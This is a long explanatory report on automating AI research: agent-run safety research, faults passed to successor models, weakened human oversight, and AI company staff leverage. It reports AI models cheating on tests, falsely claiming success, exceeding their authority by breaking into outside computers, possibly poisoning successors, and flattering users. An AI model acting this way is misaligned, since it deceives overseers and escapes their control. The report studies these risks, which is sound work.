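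Five agents worked on each fault in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent would read the literature and the other agents' results, propose a training method, write it up and train the model for about half an hour on a single chip. A separate program then scored the model on three to five tests of the fault. For each test, it measured how much of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result the method had closed. It combined these scores in a way that penalized methods for neglecting any one test. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two tests and none on a third scored zero, even though its average was 53%. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

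For all ten faults, the agents' best method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and the treated models almost always did better in conversations where another AI system tried to provoke the fault. When agents optimised against a single test, their results did not generalise, so several good tests of each fault were essential.

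Chen and colleagues also asked 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. For three of the faults, no human idea achieved a positive score without damaging the model's other abilities. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no difference. The agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for the researchers.

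Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair to the researchers, who could not see how an idea performed and then improve it, which is most of what research involves. The agents' figure, by contrast, is the best of about 150 attempts, so it partly reflects luck. The agents' methods also left much of the problem unsolved. In repeat runs on models agreeing with users' false beliefs, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

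Still, the study disproves the claim that AI systems can't do useful safety research. It provides much less evidence about whether safety research will fall behind, because Chen and colleagues chose faults that researchers had already studied widely and could measure. People had already done the fuzzy work of recognising each fault, deciding that it mattered and building tests for it. A fault that first appears in next year's models will have no tests, so agents would have nothing to optimise.

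Slow feedback is another problem. The agents could try many ideas because each training run took only half an hour, but some faults may appear only after a model has been working for days. Chen and colleagues warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capability, which is the original argument. They also did not test whether the improvements would survive the extensive further training that companies give their models.

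Automated safety research can cover a growing share of known problems, but finding unknown ones still requires people, or AI systems with better judgement than today's. Companies could use the time that agents save to look for new faults, but they could also cite measured improvement on known ones as a reason to speed up development.

### Faults that pass from one model to the next

Once AI systems build their own successors, a fault in one model can affect the next. A model might have a serious fault that its developers have missed, and it might also do important work on its successor, such as producing training data or writing the tests that the successor must pass. If the fault affects this work and nobody notices, the successor may have the same fault or a new one, and it will then help build the model after it.

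This could happen deliberately. Chan and colleagues warn that misaligned systems could "poison" the development of their successors. In 2026 several AI companies and the UK's AI Security Institute reported cases in which agents had exceeded their authority during tests, sometimes by breaking into outside organisations' computers. These cases show that agents will sometimes use unauthorised means to pursue a task, but they don't show an agent trying to shape its successor's aims. That would be considerably harder, because the agent would face the same problem as its developers, who don't know how to give a model exactly the aims they want.

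Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI systems, once judged safe, helps developers assess the safety of the next. They think this plan could fail even if no system tries to sabotage it. An honest mistake in an early assessment could let a dangerous model through, and that model would then help to assess its successors.

If each generation's assessment has a 5% chance of missing a serious fault, the chance of getting through ten generations without a miss is 0.95 to the power of 10, or about 60%. This assumes that the chances are independent and that nobody finds an old fault later, so it probably overstates the risk when developers keep rechecking. But a faster loop leaves them less time to recheck.

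More evidence may not help much, because it may all share a weakness. Suppose that a model is dangerous and that ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing the danger. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on the same false assumption about how models behave, and that assumption would make them all fail, the chance rises to about 10%. Research by many copies of one AI system is especially vulnerable to this problem, because the copies share their training and therefore many of their errors.

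Human researchers share false assumptions too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible substance called the ether, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Researchers usually discover and correct such errors when a wrong theory fails a later test, but the test that exposes a false assumption about a powerful AI system might be a disaster.

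Today's models make mistakes that matter for this kind of work. On coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of cases. In the August study, Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). Most of these agents had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by luck, and none of the methods reported as results came from cheating. That is reassuring about these agents, but they were not trying hard to avoid detection, and the monitor was another copy of the same model.

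The August study also included a small version of the chain. An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours choosing training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten faults, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full alignment training. So a weaker model can pass on improvements to a stronger one, as well as faults. But the agent had optimised against the same audit, and the early version had already received some alignment training. The experiment was not designed to test whether Sonnet 5 also passed on faults that the audit does not cover.

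### Losing the ability to check

The fourth argument is that people could lose the ability to oversee AI research if they stop doing it themselves. To intervene, they must notice that something is wrong and know what to do about it, and researchers learn both largely by doing research. If AI systems take over the work, people will have fewer chances to notice problems, and their skills will decline or, among new recruits, never develop. Human oversight could then continue formally without being effective.

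The two failed conference papers illustrate this, because their reviewers had spent months researching the same questions. A reviewer who had only read agents' papers might have found the conclusions plausible. There is less evidence that researchers are losing these skills, since agents have done most of the coding at frontier companies for only about a year.

The long, safe use of compilers does not show that AI research agents would be safe too. Programmers have relied on compilers to translate their code into processor instructions for decades, and software has not become uncontrollable, even though most programmers could not check the output. But a compiler does a narrow, well-defined job, and engineers have tested the common ones for years, whereas an AI research agent does open-ended work and the company may replace it with a different model within months.

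Making AI systems explain themselves might help people keep up, but it also gives them more to review. In the August study, each agent had to describe its method in a short paper before it saw any results, so that it could not invent a justification afterwards. A second model checked that the paper matched the code. These were sensible precautions, but the study produced 1,601 papers on ten faults. Bowkis and colleagues expect people to review such volumes hastily and miss more errors. They also think the agents' mistakes may be unlike human ones, and so harder to spot. Future safety arguments, they add, may rely on concepts people cannot follow.

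Companies would have to accept slower progress and higher costs if they wanted people to keep their skills. One professor told Field and colleagues that once AI systems can run the whole research cycle, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies will try to remove the humans. A company could instead have its staff repeat a sample of the agents' experiments, but it would be paying them for work that agents could do faster and more cheaply. A company that falls behind its rivals will find this hard to justify, especially if the checks have not found any problems for a while.

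### Progress behind closed doors

The last argument is that the fastest and most dangerous progress could take place before people outside AI companies know about it. A frontier company uses its newest models internally first, and it may have good commercial reasons not to release one that is excellent at AI research. Outside researchers, regulators and the public learn about AI's abilities mainly from released models.

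According to the abstract of Field and colleagues' paper, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such advanced systems for their own use. But in the results section, only half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected companies to keep models capable of AI research internal. A fifth expected companies to release them, and the rest thought it would depend on the company or the circumstances. The paper doesn't explain the difference, so the lower figure is safer to use.

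The most common reason for expecting secrecy, given in 12 interviews, was that releasing a model would also speed up competitors. Participants in 10 interviews mentioned scarce compute, since chips that serve customers cannot run experiments. One former company researcher suggested that $100,000 of compute might do research worth $1 million in salaries. But participants in another 10 interviews made the opposite argument, that companies need revenue and have to impress investors. A startup founder pointed out that the leading companies have to raise enormous sums every year, which is difficult without a product to show.

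Companies can also sell a weaker version of a model and keep the full one for themselves. Anthropic has already done something like this, with the limits on Fable 5 and the three unreleased models in METR's data. Neither case shows that Anthropic was hiding a danger, and restricting a model that can speed up AI research may be the responsible choice. But the public knows about the three models only because Anthropic chose to let METR investigate.

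Leaks and imitation would limit how long a company could keep its lead. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that openly available models trail the best closed ones by about four months. But if progress became ten times as fast and that gap stayed the same, a four-month lead would equal more than three years of progress at the old pace. A lead of that size would give the company's leaders unusual power.

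Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or do not specify what companies must report. In a February 2026 essay in Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball predicts that this automation will take place "almost entirely behind closed doors". But he wants policymakers to keep "the hysterics to a minimum" and treat it as an ordinary, technical policy problem, starting with a targeted measure to make the process more visible.

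Ball's case is stronger because it doesn't depend on whether an intelligence explosion is coming. Better information would be useful even if progress stalls and essential if it accelerates, and gathering it costs far less than stopping research. Governments already station inspectors at nuclear plants and supervise banks closely. His approach also avoids drastic rules based on a forecast that may be wrong.

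It assumes that someone will recognise when ordinary measures are no longer enough, and Ball gives a reason to doubt this. He compares the public to a person at the roadside who sees one car pass at 200 miles an hour and another at 300, and who may hardly notice a difference that is huge to anyone in the car. Unless inspectors are already inside the companies, employees will be the first to notice.

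## What leverage do AI company staff have today?

Employees have leverage when they can influence their company's decisions because it would lose something if they refused to cooperate. Any employee who notices a danger can ask the company to change course, but the company has more reason to listen to employees with leverage. Some AI researchers have a lot of it. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group who challenge their executives, shape company policy and complicate negotiations with the US government.

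### Where the leverage comes from

Scarce skill is the most obvious source of leverage. Tom Davidson told Transformer that the number of top researchers behind the biggest innovations might be only in the "double digits". Meta reportedly offered signing bonuses of $100 million to hire such researchers away from rivals, and Curi reports that the largest pay packages in 2025 reached hundreds of millions of dollars. Most of the thousands of people at a frontier company are much easier to replace.

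A researcher can also threaten to leave for a rival, in which case the company would lose them and have to compete with them. The threat is credible in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters, because courts there do not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. But it works better for demanding more money than for demanding more caution, because someone who thinks the whole industry is moving too fast gains little by joining another company in it.

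Unwritten knowledge makes staff harder to replace than their skill alone would. Someone who has worked on a training system for two years knows which ideas failed and why a strange-looking setting has to stay as it is. An equally talented newcomer might need months to learn this. How much leverage this gives staff is hard to say, because a company may discover what it depended on only after someone leaves.

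An employee gives up less by refusing a task than by resigning, and a refusal can stop a project if nobody else is willing or able to do the work. In 2018, nine engineers at Google's cloud business refused to build an "air gap", a security feature that physically separates a customer's data from everyone else's. Google needed it to compete for sensitive military contracts. Bloomberg reported that the company postponed the feature after the engineers objected. But these engineers were influential, and a manager can usually reassign a more routine task.

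Staff also know what the company is doing, and can withdraw their cooperation by telling the board, a regulator or a journalist. An easily replaced engineer who has seen an alarming test result can reveal it as easily as a famous scientist, and can still do so after leaving. But disclosure is risky. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* warns that companies check how often each employee opened a document that later leaked, on the theory that someone agonising over whether to leak it will have read it more often than most.

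### Pay is not influence

A researcher with an offer from a rival can often get a raise. Changing a company's decision is harder because it affects everyone, not just one person's contract. A company might well prefer to pay an unhappy researcher another $10 million and continue the project they object to. High pay is therefore evidence that a researcher could influence decisions, but it doesn't show that they do.

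An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep their best researchers. Executives who believe this will consider what those researchers want before anyone threatens to leave.

A few employees are important enough to have leverage individually. The rest need to act together, because a company can replace one engineer fairly quickly but not several hundred at once. Astral Codex Ten argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out together, their company would want to negotiate whether or not the law required it to. That is plausible but largely untested, since no frontier AI company is publicly known to have faced a strike by its researchers over safety. Organising a strike would also be difficult, because each person takes a risk by joining, may prefer to let colleagues take that risk, and may have different goals from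 the others.

### How shares tie people down and set them free

AI companies pay much of their staff's compensation in shares that vest, or become the employee's to keep, gradually. An employee who receives $4 million in shares that vest in equal parts over four years would give up $3 million by leaving after one year. This gives the company leverage over the employee, which it can renew by granting more shares before the old ones have vested.

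Vested shares can still discourage staff from leaving, because employees of a private company can usually sell only when the company arranges a sale. Once the company lists on a stock exchange, they can sell on the market, though often only after several months. Anthropic has now listed its shares, which fell below their initial price in November, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. Employees who have sold enough shares to live on can afford to resign over a disagreement.

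Until they sell their shares, employees have a financial interest in the company's growth. If a delayed release cuts the share price by a tenth, someone with $5 million in shares loses $500,000. People don't always follow their financial interests, but any plan that relies on staff to slow a company down has to account for the money many employees would lose.

### Five cases

The five best-known cases since 2018 differ greatly in how many people took part and what they wanted:

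| Case | Who took part | Demand | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | About 4,000 Google employees, roughly 5% of staff | Cancel a Pentagon contract and never build warfare technology | Google did not renew the contract and pledged not to build AI weapons, but dropped the pledge in 2025 |
| OpenAI's board, 2023 | More than 700 of about 770 employees | Bring back Sam Altman and replace the board | Altman returned within five days and most of the directors left |
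| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | A few former employees, then 13 signatories of an open letter | Let staff and former staff criticise the company and warn about risks | OpenAI dropped the disputed terms, but the letter's wider demands had less success |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, 2026 | 1,134 signatories at launch | US support for tools to control the pace of automated AI research | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request |
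| Jacob Coxon, 2026 | One Anthropic researcher | Coordination between companies, possibly a temporary halt | Enormous publicity, but no concession clearly due to him |

### Google and Project Maven

Google had agreed to help the Pentagon use AI to identify objects in drone footage. After the work became widely known inside the company in early 2018, staff wrote to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, asking him to cancel it. About a dozen people resigned. In June, Google told employees that it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published AI principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons.

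Staff deserve much of the credit, since they had asked for both things and Google had shown no sign of planning either. But conceding was also easy for Google, because the contract was reportedly worth between $9 million and $15 million, a small sum for the company, and the press coverage was embarrassing. Google also finished the existing work and said it would keep working with the military in other areas. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, so the protest changed Google's conduct much more than the military's.

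In February 2025, Google removed the weapons pledge from its principles. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead. Staff had won the pledge in 2018 but had no power to enforce it, so keeping it depended on Google's leaders or on another protest as strong as the first. It is unclear whether staff had less leverage by 2025 or fewer of them objected.

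### The letter that brought Altman back

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Three days later, employees published a letter threatening to move to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated him. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had promised them all jobs.

Staff at an AI company have never acted from a stronger position. Nearly everyone signed the letter, they wanted the same thing, and they had somewhere else to work. If they had left, the board would have been running a company with almost no employees. Three of the four directors who had dismissed Altman left the board, including Ilya Sutskever, who had changed his mind and signed the letter. Altman did not regain his board seat until March 2024, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

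The staff probably couldn't have brought Altman back alone. Microsoft's offer made their threat credible, and other investors were also pressing for his return. But the offer would have worried the board much less if only 50 people had wanted to accept it.

This case is also the best reason not to treat staff leverage as a safety measure. An internal check is a person, body or rule inside a company that can stop, delay or expose its leaders' decisions. OpenAI's board was one, and the staff used their leverage to reverse its dismissal of the chief executive. The board was not necessarily right. It explained its decision badly, and a law firm's review later concluded that product safety concerns had not caused the dismissal. But staff who can force a company to restore its chief executive could also force it to abandon a justified safety decision.

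Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. Investors had been about to buy shares from them at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put that sale at risk. Loyalty to Altman and anger at the board probably mattered too. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that staff had heard the company would collapse without him and that some feared retaliation if they opposed his return. We can't tell from the number of signatures how much each motive mattered.

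### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticise the company. People who refused could lose their vested shares. These terms gave OpenAI leverage over former employees, even though vested shares normally make it easier to leave and speak freely.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left over safety concerns, refused to sign, though he believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's wealth. After the report, Altman said he was embarrassed by the terms and that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. Within a week, the company told former employees that it would not enforce the ban on criticism, except where both sides had agreed not to criticise each other, and would not cancel their shares.

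A handful of people and one journalist achieved a clear change in a few days. The former employees no longer had any work to withhold, so their leverage came from what they knew and could show. It helped that the agreements were hard to defend in public and that OpenAI lost little by changing them. Some people may have stayed silent because of the terms, even though OpenAI never carried out the threat, but nobody knows how many.

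The "Right to Warn" letter followed in June. Eleven of its 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI staff, and two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously. The signatories wanted companies to stop banning criticism about risks, to set up an anonymous way for staff to reach the board, regulators and independent experts, and to support a culture of open criticism. They also wanted protection for staff who make confidential information about risks public after other channels have failed.

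OpenAI had already dropped its ban on criticism by then, so the letter didn't cause that change. OpenAI responded to the letter by pointing to an anonymous hotline it already had. The letter may have influenced lawmakers more than it influenced OpenAI, as California has since given AI company staff some legal protection when they report serious risks. The signatories' demand for a right to publish confidential information was far more threatening to companies than a promise not to punish criticism, which may be why it made less progress.

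### A letter the executives signed

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" needed to control the pace of automated AI development. It did not ask any company to slow down yet. It launched on 28 July with signatures from 1,134 AI staff (Stan, 2026), and the total later passed 1,300.

That is a lot of people but a small share of the workforce. On the evening of the launch, Andrew Trask divided the signatures by the number of employees on LinkedIn and got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google and its AI division (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety at OpenAI, later guessed that 8 to 10% of all frontier company employees had signed (thezvi, *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*). She counted 1,386 signatures,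 so her guess implies a workforce of about 14,000 to 17,000, compared with 26,000 in Trask's count. The difference may come from whether sales, office and other staff are included. Senior researchers signed at much higher rates than either estimate.

Company leaders were among the signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) reports that Altman suggested the same day that pacing AI development might be necessary. The statement is hard to describe as pressure on a chief executive who signed it. The signatories also made no threat, and The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that two outside nonprofits helped organise the statement.

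The signatories did not all want the same thing. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis. The letter's broad wording made it easier to collect signatures, but it also makes the letter weak evidence of how many people would strike or resign to slow their own company down.

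Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request. thezvi's *AI #196* reports that in late November, OpenAI published figures on how its initial training had improved over time and proposed using them to measure pace. The letter may have encouraged this, but so may the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had acknowledged a week before the letter came out. The letter's clearest achievement was to let people at competing companies see how many others shared their concern.

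Persuading one company to slow down achieves less if its rivals continue. Astral Codex Ten suggests that organised staff at both OpenAI and Anthropic could refuse to build models whose reasoning is harder for people to monitor. OpenAI's leaders could then no longer tell their researchers that Anthropic would build them first. The essay acknowledges that such an agreement might be legally borderline, and that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still go ahead.

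### A resignation and three dismissals

Coxon helped train models at OpenAI, then joined Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence and gambling with people's lives. He called for coordination between companies and thought a temporary halt to improving models might be necessary. He also urged researchers to use the moment to demand different conditions, according to *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, a report in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ.

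Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, reports that Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. Giving up the shares made him more believable, although he still owned shares in OpenAI. He had no scandal to reveal and said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he worried about what competition would make the company do later.

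The site's counter showed more than 115 million views of the post within about a day. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly said that Coxon was correct and that the company did not yet have a plan. Four days after the resignation, Altman promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to employees'.

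The summer's security incidents and the July letter had already put pressure on the companies, so Coxon may not be the reason for that promise. He acknowledged that his departure would not slow the race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. Resigning also means giving up some leverage. Coxon can still speak in public, but unlike the colleagues who agreed with him and stayed, he can no longer refuse a task or see what Anthropic does next.

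Staying has its own risks. On 1 October, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. According to The Standard's *OpenAI says three staffers fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*, Korbak had written three weeks earlier that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did and very happy that he was allowed to say so. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI was looking for the source of a leak about a new model design and had asked the three to unlock their personal phones.

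In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the leak and say they worked with outside safety groups as their jobs required. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reports OpenAI's reply that the three broke clear rules on sensitive information and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI refers to a breach of trust beyond what the three describe but does not explain it, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

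Either way, three well-known specialists lost their jobs even though 394 OpenAI employees had signed the same petition as Wang. Hundreds of colleagues may share a general concern without being willing to stop work if one of them is fired. The three also say that their dismissal has made former colleagues afraid to speak. If so, it has weakened the leverage of the remaining staff.

### Objections that leave no record

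Much of the influence that staff claim is harder to trace than in these cases. OpenAI researchers and other employees told Curi they had helped move the company from resisting AI regulation toward supporting some of it, including a transparency bill in Illinois and an auditing bill in California. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also cancelled a planned $25 million donation to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. OpenAI says its policy positions depend on what it sees in its own technology. Political hostility to AI had also grown, which gave executives another reason to compromise. All of these explanations could be partly true.

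Successful private objections are even harder to find. If a researcher persuades a manager to delay a launch, both may have good reasons not to tell anyone, but a researcher whose manager refuses may resign in public or talk to a journalist. The public record therefore probably overrepresents failed objections. But it also leaves out people who objected, lost the argument and went back to work, and people who never objected because they thought it would be pointless.

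In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thinks pressure from staff and outsiders has a remarkable record, partly because companies fear losing talent if employees decide they work for the bad guys. He advocates more such pressure, and public cases are the easiest for him to count.

A recent example shows how little outsiders can tell about staff influence. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report from late November, drew on more than two dozen sources. Some insiders wanted the companies to stop training new models, while others thought they could fix the problems, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back releases even when this was costly, and OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could delay them.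 Those policies might be a response to staff, to the test results that alarmed the staff, or to both. Finding out would require knowing who objected to each release, what they asked for, and what the company had planned before they objected.

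## How would automated research change that leverage?

If AI systems could do the research that staff do now, a company would lose less when staff refused to work and could more easily ignore them. The journalist Garrison Lovely argues in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* that frontier researchers are irreplaceable for now, but are building systems that would let companies replace them with computer chips. He expects their leverage to disappear first and everyone else's later.

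Under this claim, researchers lose their leverage once the company could carry on just as well without them, even if it keeps them all. If agents do 99% of the work but nothing gets finished without the 1% that staff do, the company still depends on its staff.

Pay can be a misleading measure of leverage because it can rise while leverage falls. Daniel Keum, a professor at Columbia Business School, told Quartz (2026) that a junior associate at a law firm who could once demand 20% of billable hours now bills more but takes 10%, because the firm could use AI instead. If AI let the associate bill three times as much, 10% would still be a raise.

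### A bargain with and without AI

Economists often analyse such situations with a model by the mathematician John Nash. Two sides can produce something together and have to agree on how to divide it. Each has a fallback, which is what it is left with if they don't agree. Nash's solution is the division that maximises the product of the two sides' gains over their fallbacks. When they are dividing money and neither has any other advantage, the product is largest if both gain the same amount. Each side therefore gets its fallback plus half of what remains:

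staff's payment = S + (Y − S − C)/2

Y is what the company and its staff produce together, S is what staff could earn elsewhere, and C is what the company could produce without them. The numbers below are made up for illustration.

| Situation | Joint output (Y) | Company's fallback (C) | Staff's fallback (S) | Staff get | Staff's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 100 | 10 | 20 | 55 | 55% |
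| AI can do much of the work alone | 100 | 70 | 20 | 25 | 25% |
| Rivals have automated too | 100 | 70 | 5 | 17.5 | 17.5% |
| AI also raises output tenfold | 1,000 | 700 | 20 | 160 | 16% |
| Output is tenfold, but staff are indispensable | 1,000 | 10 | 20 | 505 | 50.5% |

Before automation, working together adds 70 to what the two sides could get separately. Each side takes half of that, 35, so staff get 55 in total. Once AI lets the company produce 70 by itself, working together adds only 10, and staff get 25 for the same work. If rivals automate too, they stop bidding for researchers, so the staff's fallback drops to 5 and their payment to 17.5.

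But better AI can also make the whole company more productive. If output rises to 1,000 and the company could produce 700 of it without staff, staff get 160. That is nearly three times what they started with, although their share has fallen from 55% to 16%. If the company could still produce only 10 without them, they would get 505.

The formula can be rearranged as (Y − C)/2 + S/2, so staff get half of the output that would be lost without them, plus half of their own fallback. The formula does not include the share of tasks that AI does. The output that would be lost is 90 before automation, 30 when AI can do much of the work alone, and 990 when output has grown tenfold and staff are indispensable.

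Staff could use their half of the gain to get something other than pay, such as extra safety testing before a release. Before automation, they could accept pay of 20 and insist on testing that costs the company up to 35. When AI can do much of the work alone, they could insist on testing that costs only 5. When AI also raises output tenfold, that figure rises to 140, but a month's delay then costs the company roughly ten times as much as before. The testing they could insist on has therefore fallen from 35% of output to 14%. Staff could earn almost three times as much as before automation while having less than half as much influence over decisions.

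The model treats staff as a group that can refuse together, which they have rarely managed. The think tank Brookings points out that company leaders control training budgets, and that others, often with similar ideas, replace those who resign. So companies can already replace staff who leave in protest, even without AI that does their work.

The equal split is also only an assumption. The Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, argues that institutional changes such as the decline of unions, rather than technology, have weakened typical workers' bargaining power in recent decades. This is a good reason not to treat falling leverage as inevitable. But a union's main threat is to strike, and that threat also weakens if the company can do without its members.

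### What could the company do without them?

The usual measures of automation don't directly show how much research would continue if the staff left. Anthropic's estimate that Claude leads 26% of its research and OpenAI's count of 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday both describe companies with their staff present. Without the staff, the agents might continue at almost the same pace, or they might run pointless experiments for three times as many hours as the staff used to work.

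*AI safety has 12 months left*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes this inference from automated tasks to lost leverage. It rightly argues that "we could leave" is a threat only if leaving creates a problem the company can't solve another way. It then suggests that the threat quickly weakens if AI can do 40% of a junior safety researcher's work and that share is rising fast. This is plausible for junior staff, since a company might give the other 60% to someone more senior, but it doesn't follow for people whose remaining work nobody else can do.

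Measures of what agents finish without help are a better guide to researchers' leverage. Agents working alone still often fail at research tasks that take only a few hours, so a frontier company would probably still do poorly without its researchers. The gap between what it can produce with them and without them might even be growing. If AI makes researchers twice as productive but can't yet replace them, the company loses twice as much output for each month it goes without them.

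Leverage could therefore rise for some time before it falls. While agents regularly fail in ways that people have to fix, better agents make those people more valuable. Once agents can recover from failures by themselves, further improvement raises what the company could produce without its staff, until the staff's contribution is no longer worth their pay. Lovely's phrase "near its peak" is consistent with this, although nobody can identify the peak until it has passed.

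The length of a refusal matters too. Agents might keep a research programme going tolerably well for a week and then drift without anyone to correct them, in which case a strike would do serious harm only if it lasted longer than that. Lovely describes a subtler tactic that workers at Google DeepMind in Britain, who voted to unionise in 2026, have considered. In a "research strike", they would keep making minor updates but hold back work likely to improve products such as Gemini significantly. This would work only as long as the significant improvements come from people.

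### Who would hold the remaining tasks?

Agents are worst at choosing research directions and recognising when an approach has failed, and senior people do most of this work at AI companies. Leaders will also want people they trust to divide up the compute, control access to the models and decide on releases. A company will therefore probably need its executives, its research directors and a few exceptional researchers for longer than its other staff.

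These people could gain a lot from automation. Suppose 1,000 employees shared the 55 in the first row of the table, and only 20 of them are still needed when staff get 505. Each of the 20 would receive about 460 times as much as before, while the other 980 would get whatever they could earn elsewhere.

Pay at AI companies was already very unequal in 2025. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* cites visa filings that list salaries of $200,000 to $530,000 for 29 technical staff at OpenAI and $300,000 to $690,000 for 14 at Anthropic. The filings leave out shares, so comparing these salaries with the largest pay packages exaggerates the gap, but it would still be wide if shares were included.

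Automation also reduces how much senior people need everyone else. In Hyperdimensional, Dean Ball describes how a brilliant researcher with a new idea may spend months refining it, recruiting colleagues and persuading managers to provide compute. With many automated junior researchers, the same person would still need the compute but could do without the colleagues. Today, it may be hard to find people to work on a project that most researchers consider reckless, but agents don't have to be persuaded in the same way.

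Twenty people can agree on a joint demand far more easily than a thousand can, so a small group might use its leverage more effectively. Some senior people want more caution. Constantin (2026) reports in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that OpenAI's chief scientist called for an industry slowdown on the same day that the company published its figure of 3.1 agent-workdays. But senior people usually own more shares than their juniors and work more closely with the chief executive, to whom they often owe their jobs. It also costs a company less to win over twenty people than a thousand.

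A person doing an essential task can still have no leverage if plenty of others could do it. A company might always need someone to approve training runs, for example, but hundreds of unemployed researchers might be willing to do that.

Companies may employ more people to check work as agents produce more of it, but a company can skip a safety check and still release its model. If safety staff refuse to work, the company loses output only if a law, a customer or its own leaders insist on the check. *AI safety has 12 months left* raises the possibility that companies do safety research only to keep their star capability researchers happy. In that case, safety staff depend on those researchers' leverage and would lose it when the researchers became replaceable, however good the safety staff were at their own jobs.

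### Losing influence without losing a job

Staff also influence a company by seeing what it does, arguing with its decisions and talking to other people about them. Automation could weaken all three, even if nobody intends it to and nobody is dismissed.

The simplest effect is fewer witnesses. Dozens or hundreds of people may now know enough about a major model to notice something wrong with it, and several may see any particular change. Suppose each person who sees a serious problem has a 2% chance of reporting it outside the usual chain of command. The chance that at least one person reports it is about 87% with 100 witnesses and about 10% with 5. This assumes that people decide independently, but they may be encouraged when a colleague speaks up or silenced when a colleague is dismissed. The remaining few might also see more than anyone does now. But if they are the leaders' most trusted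 colleagues, each may be less likely to report a problem than the average employee today.

Executives would also hear less disagreement. Today, an executive with an unsound plan for making a powerful model safe has to explain it to the people who will carry it out, and some of them will say why it won't work. AI agents may carry out the same plan without objecting, or even praise it, because models tend to agree with their users. Large teams can make terrible decisions too, especially when everyone shares the same assumptions, but someone is more likely to object to a bad idea if it has to go through 50 people rather than 3. A small group is also easier for an outsider to threaten or bribe.

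Employees can lose this influence while keeping their salaries and titles. A manager might start giving urgent experiments to agents because they are available overnight. After a year, the researchers might have comfortable jobs on side projects and not know what is in the next model. Lawyers, salespeople and policy staff would then know less too, because they learn much of what they know about a model from the researchers who built it. So would friends at other companies and, occasionally, journalists and officials.

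Competition makes all of this more likely. OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that doesn't necessarily reflect the company's views, describes a hypothetical business whose AI systems do nearly everything better than people, even people with AI tools. If human involvement only slows the business down, its managers have a strong incentive to step back. Investors might call it irresponsible to keep people closely involved.

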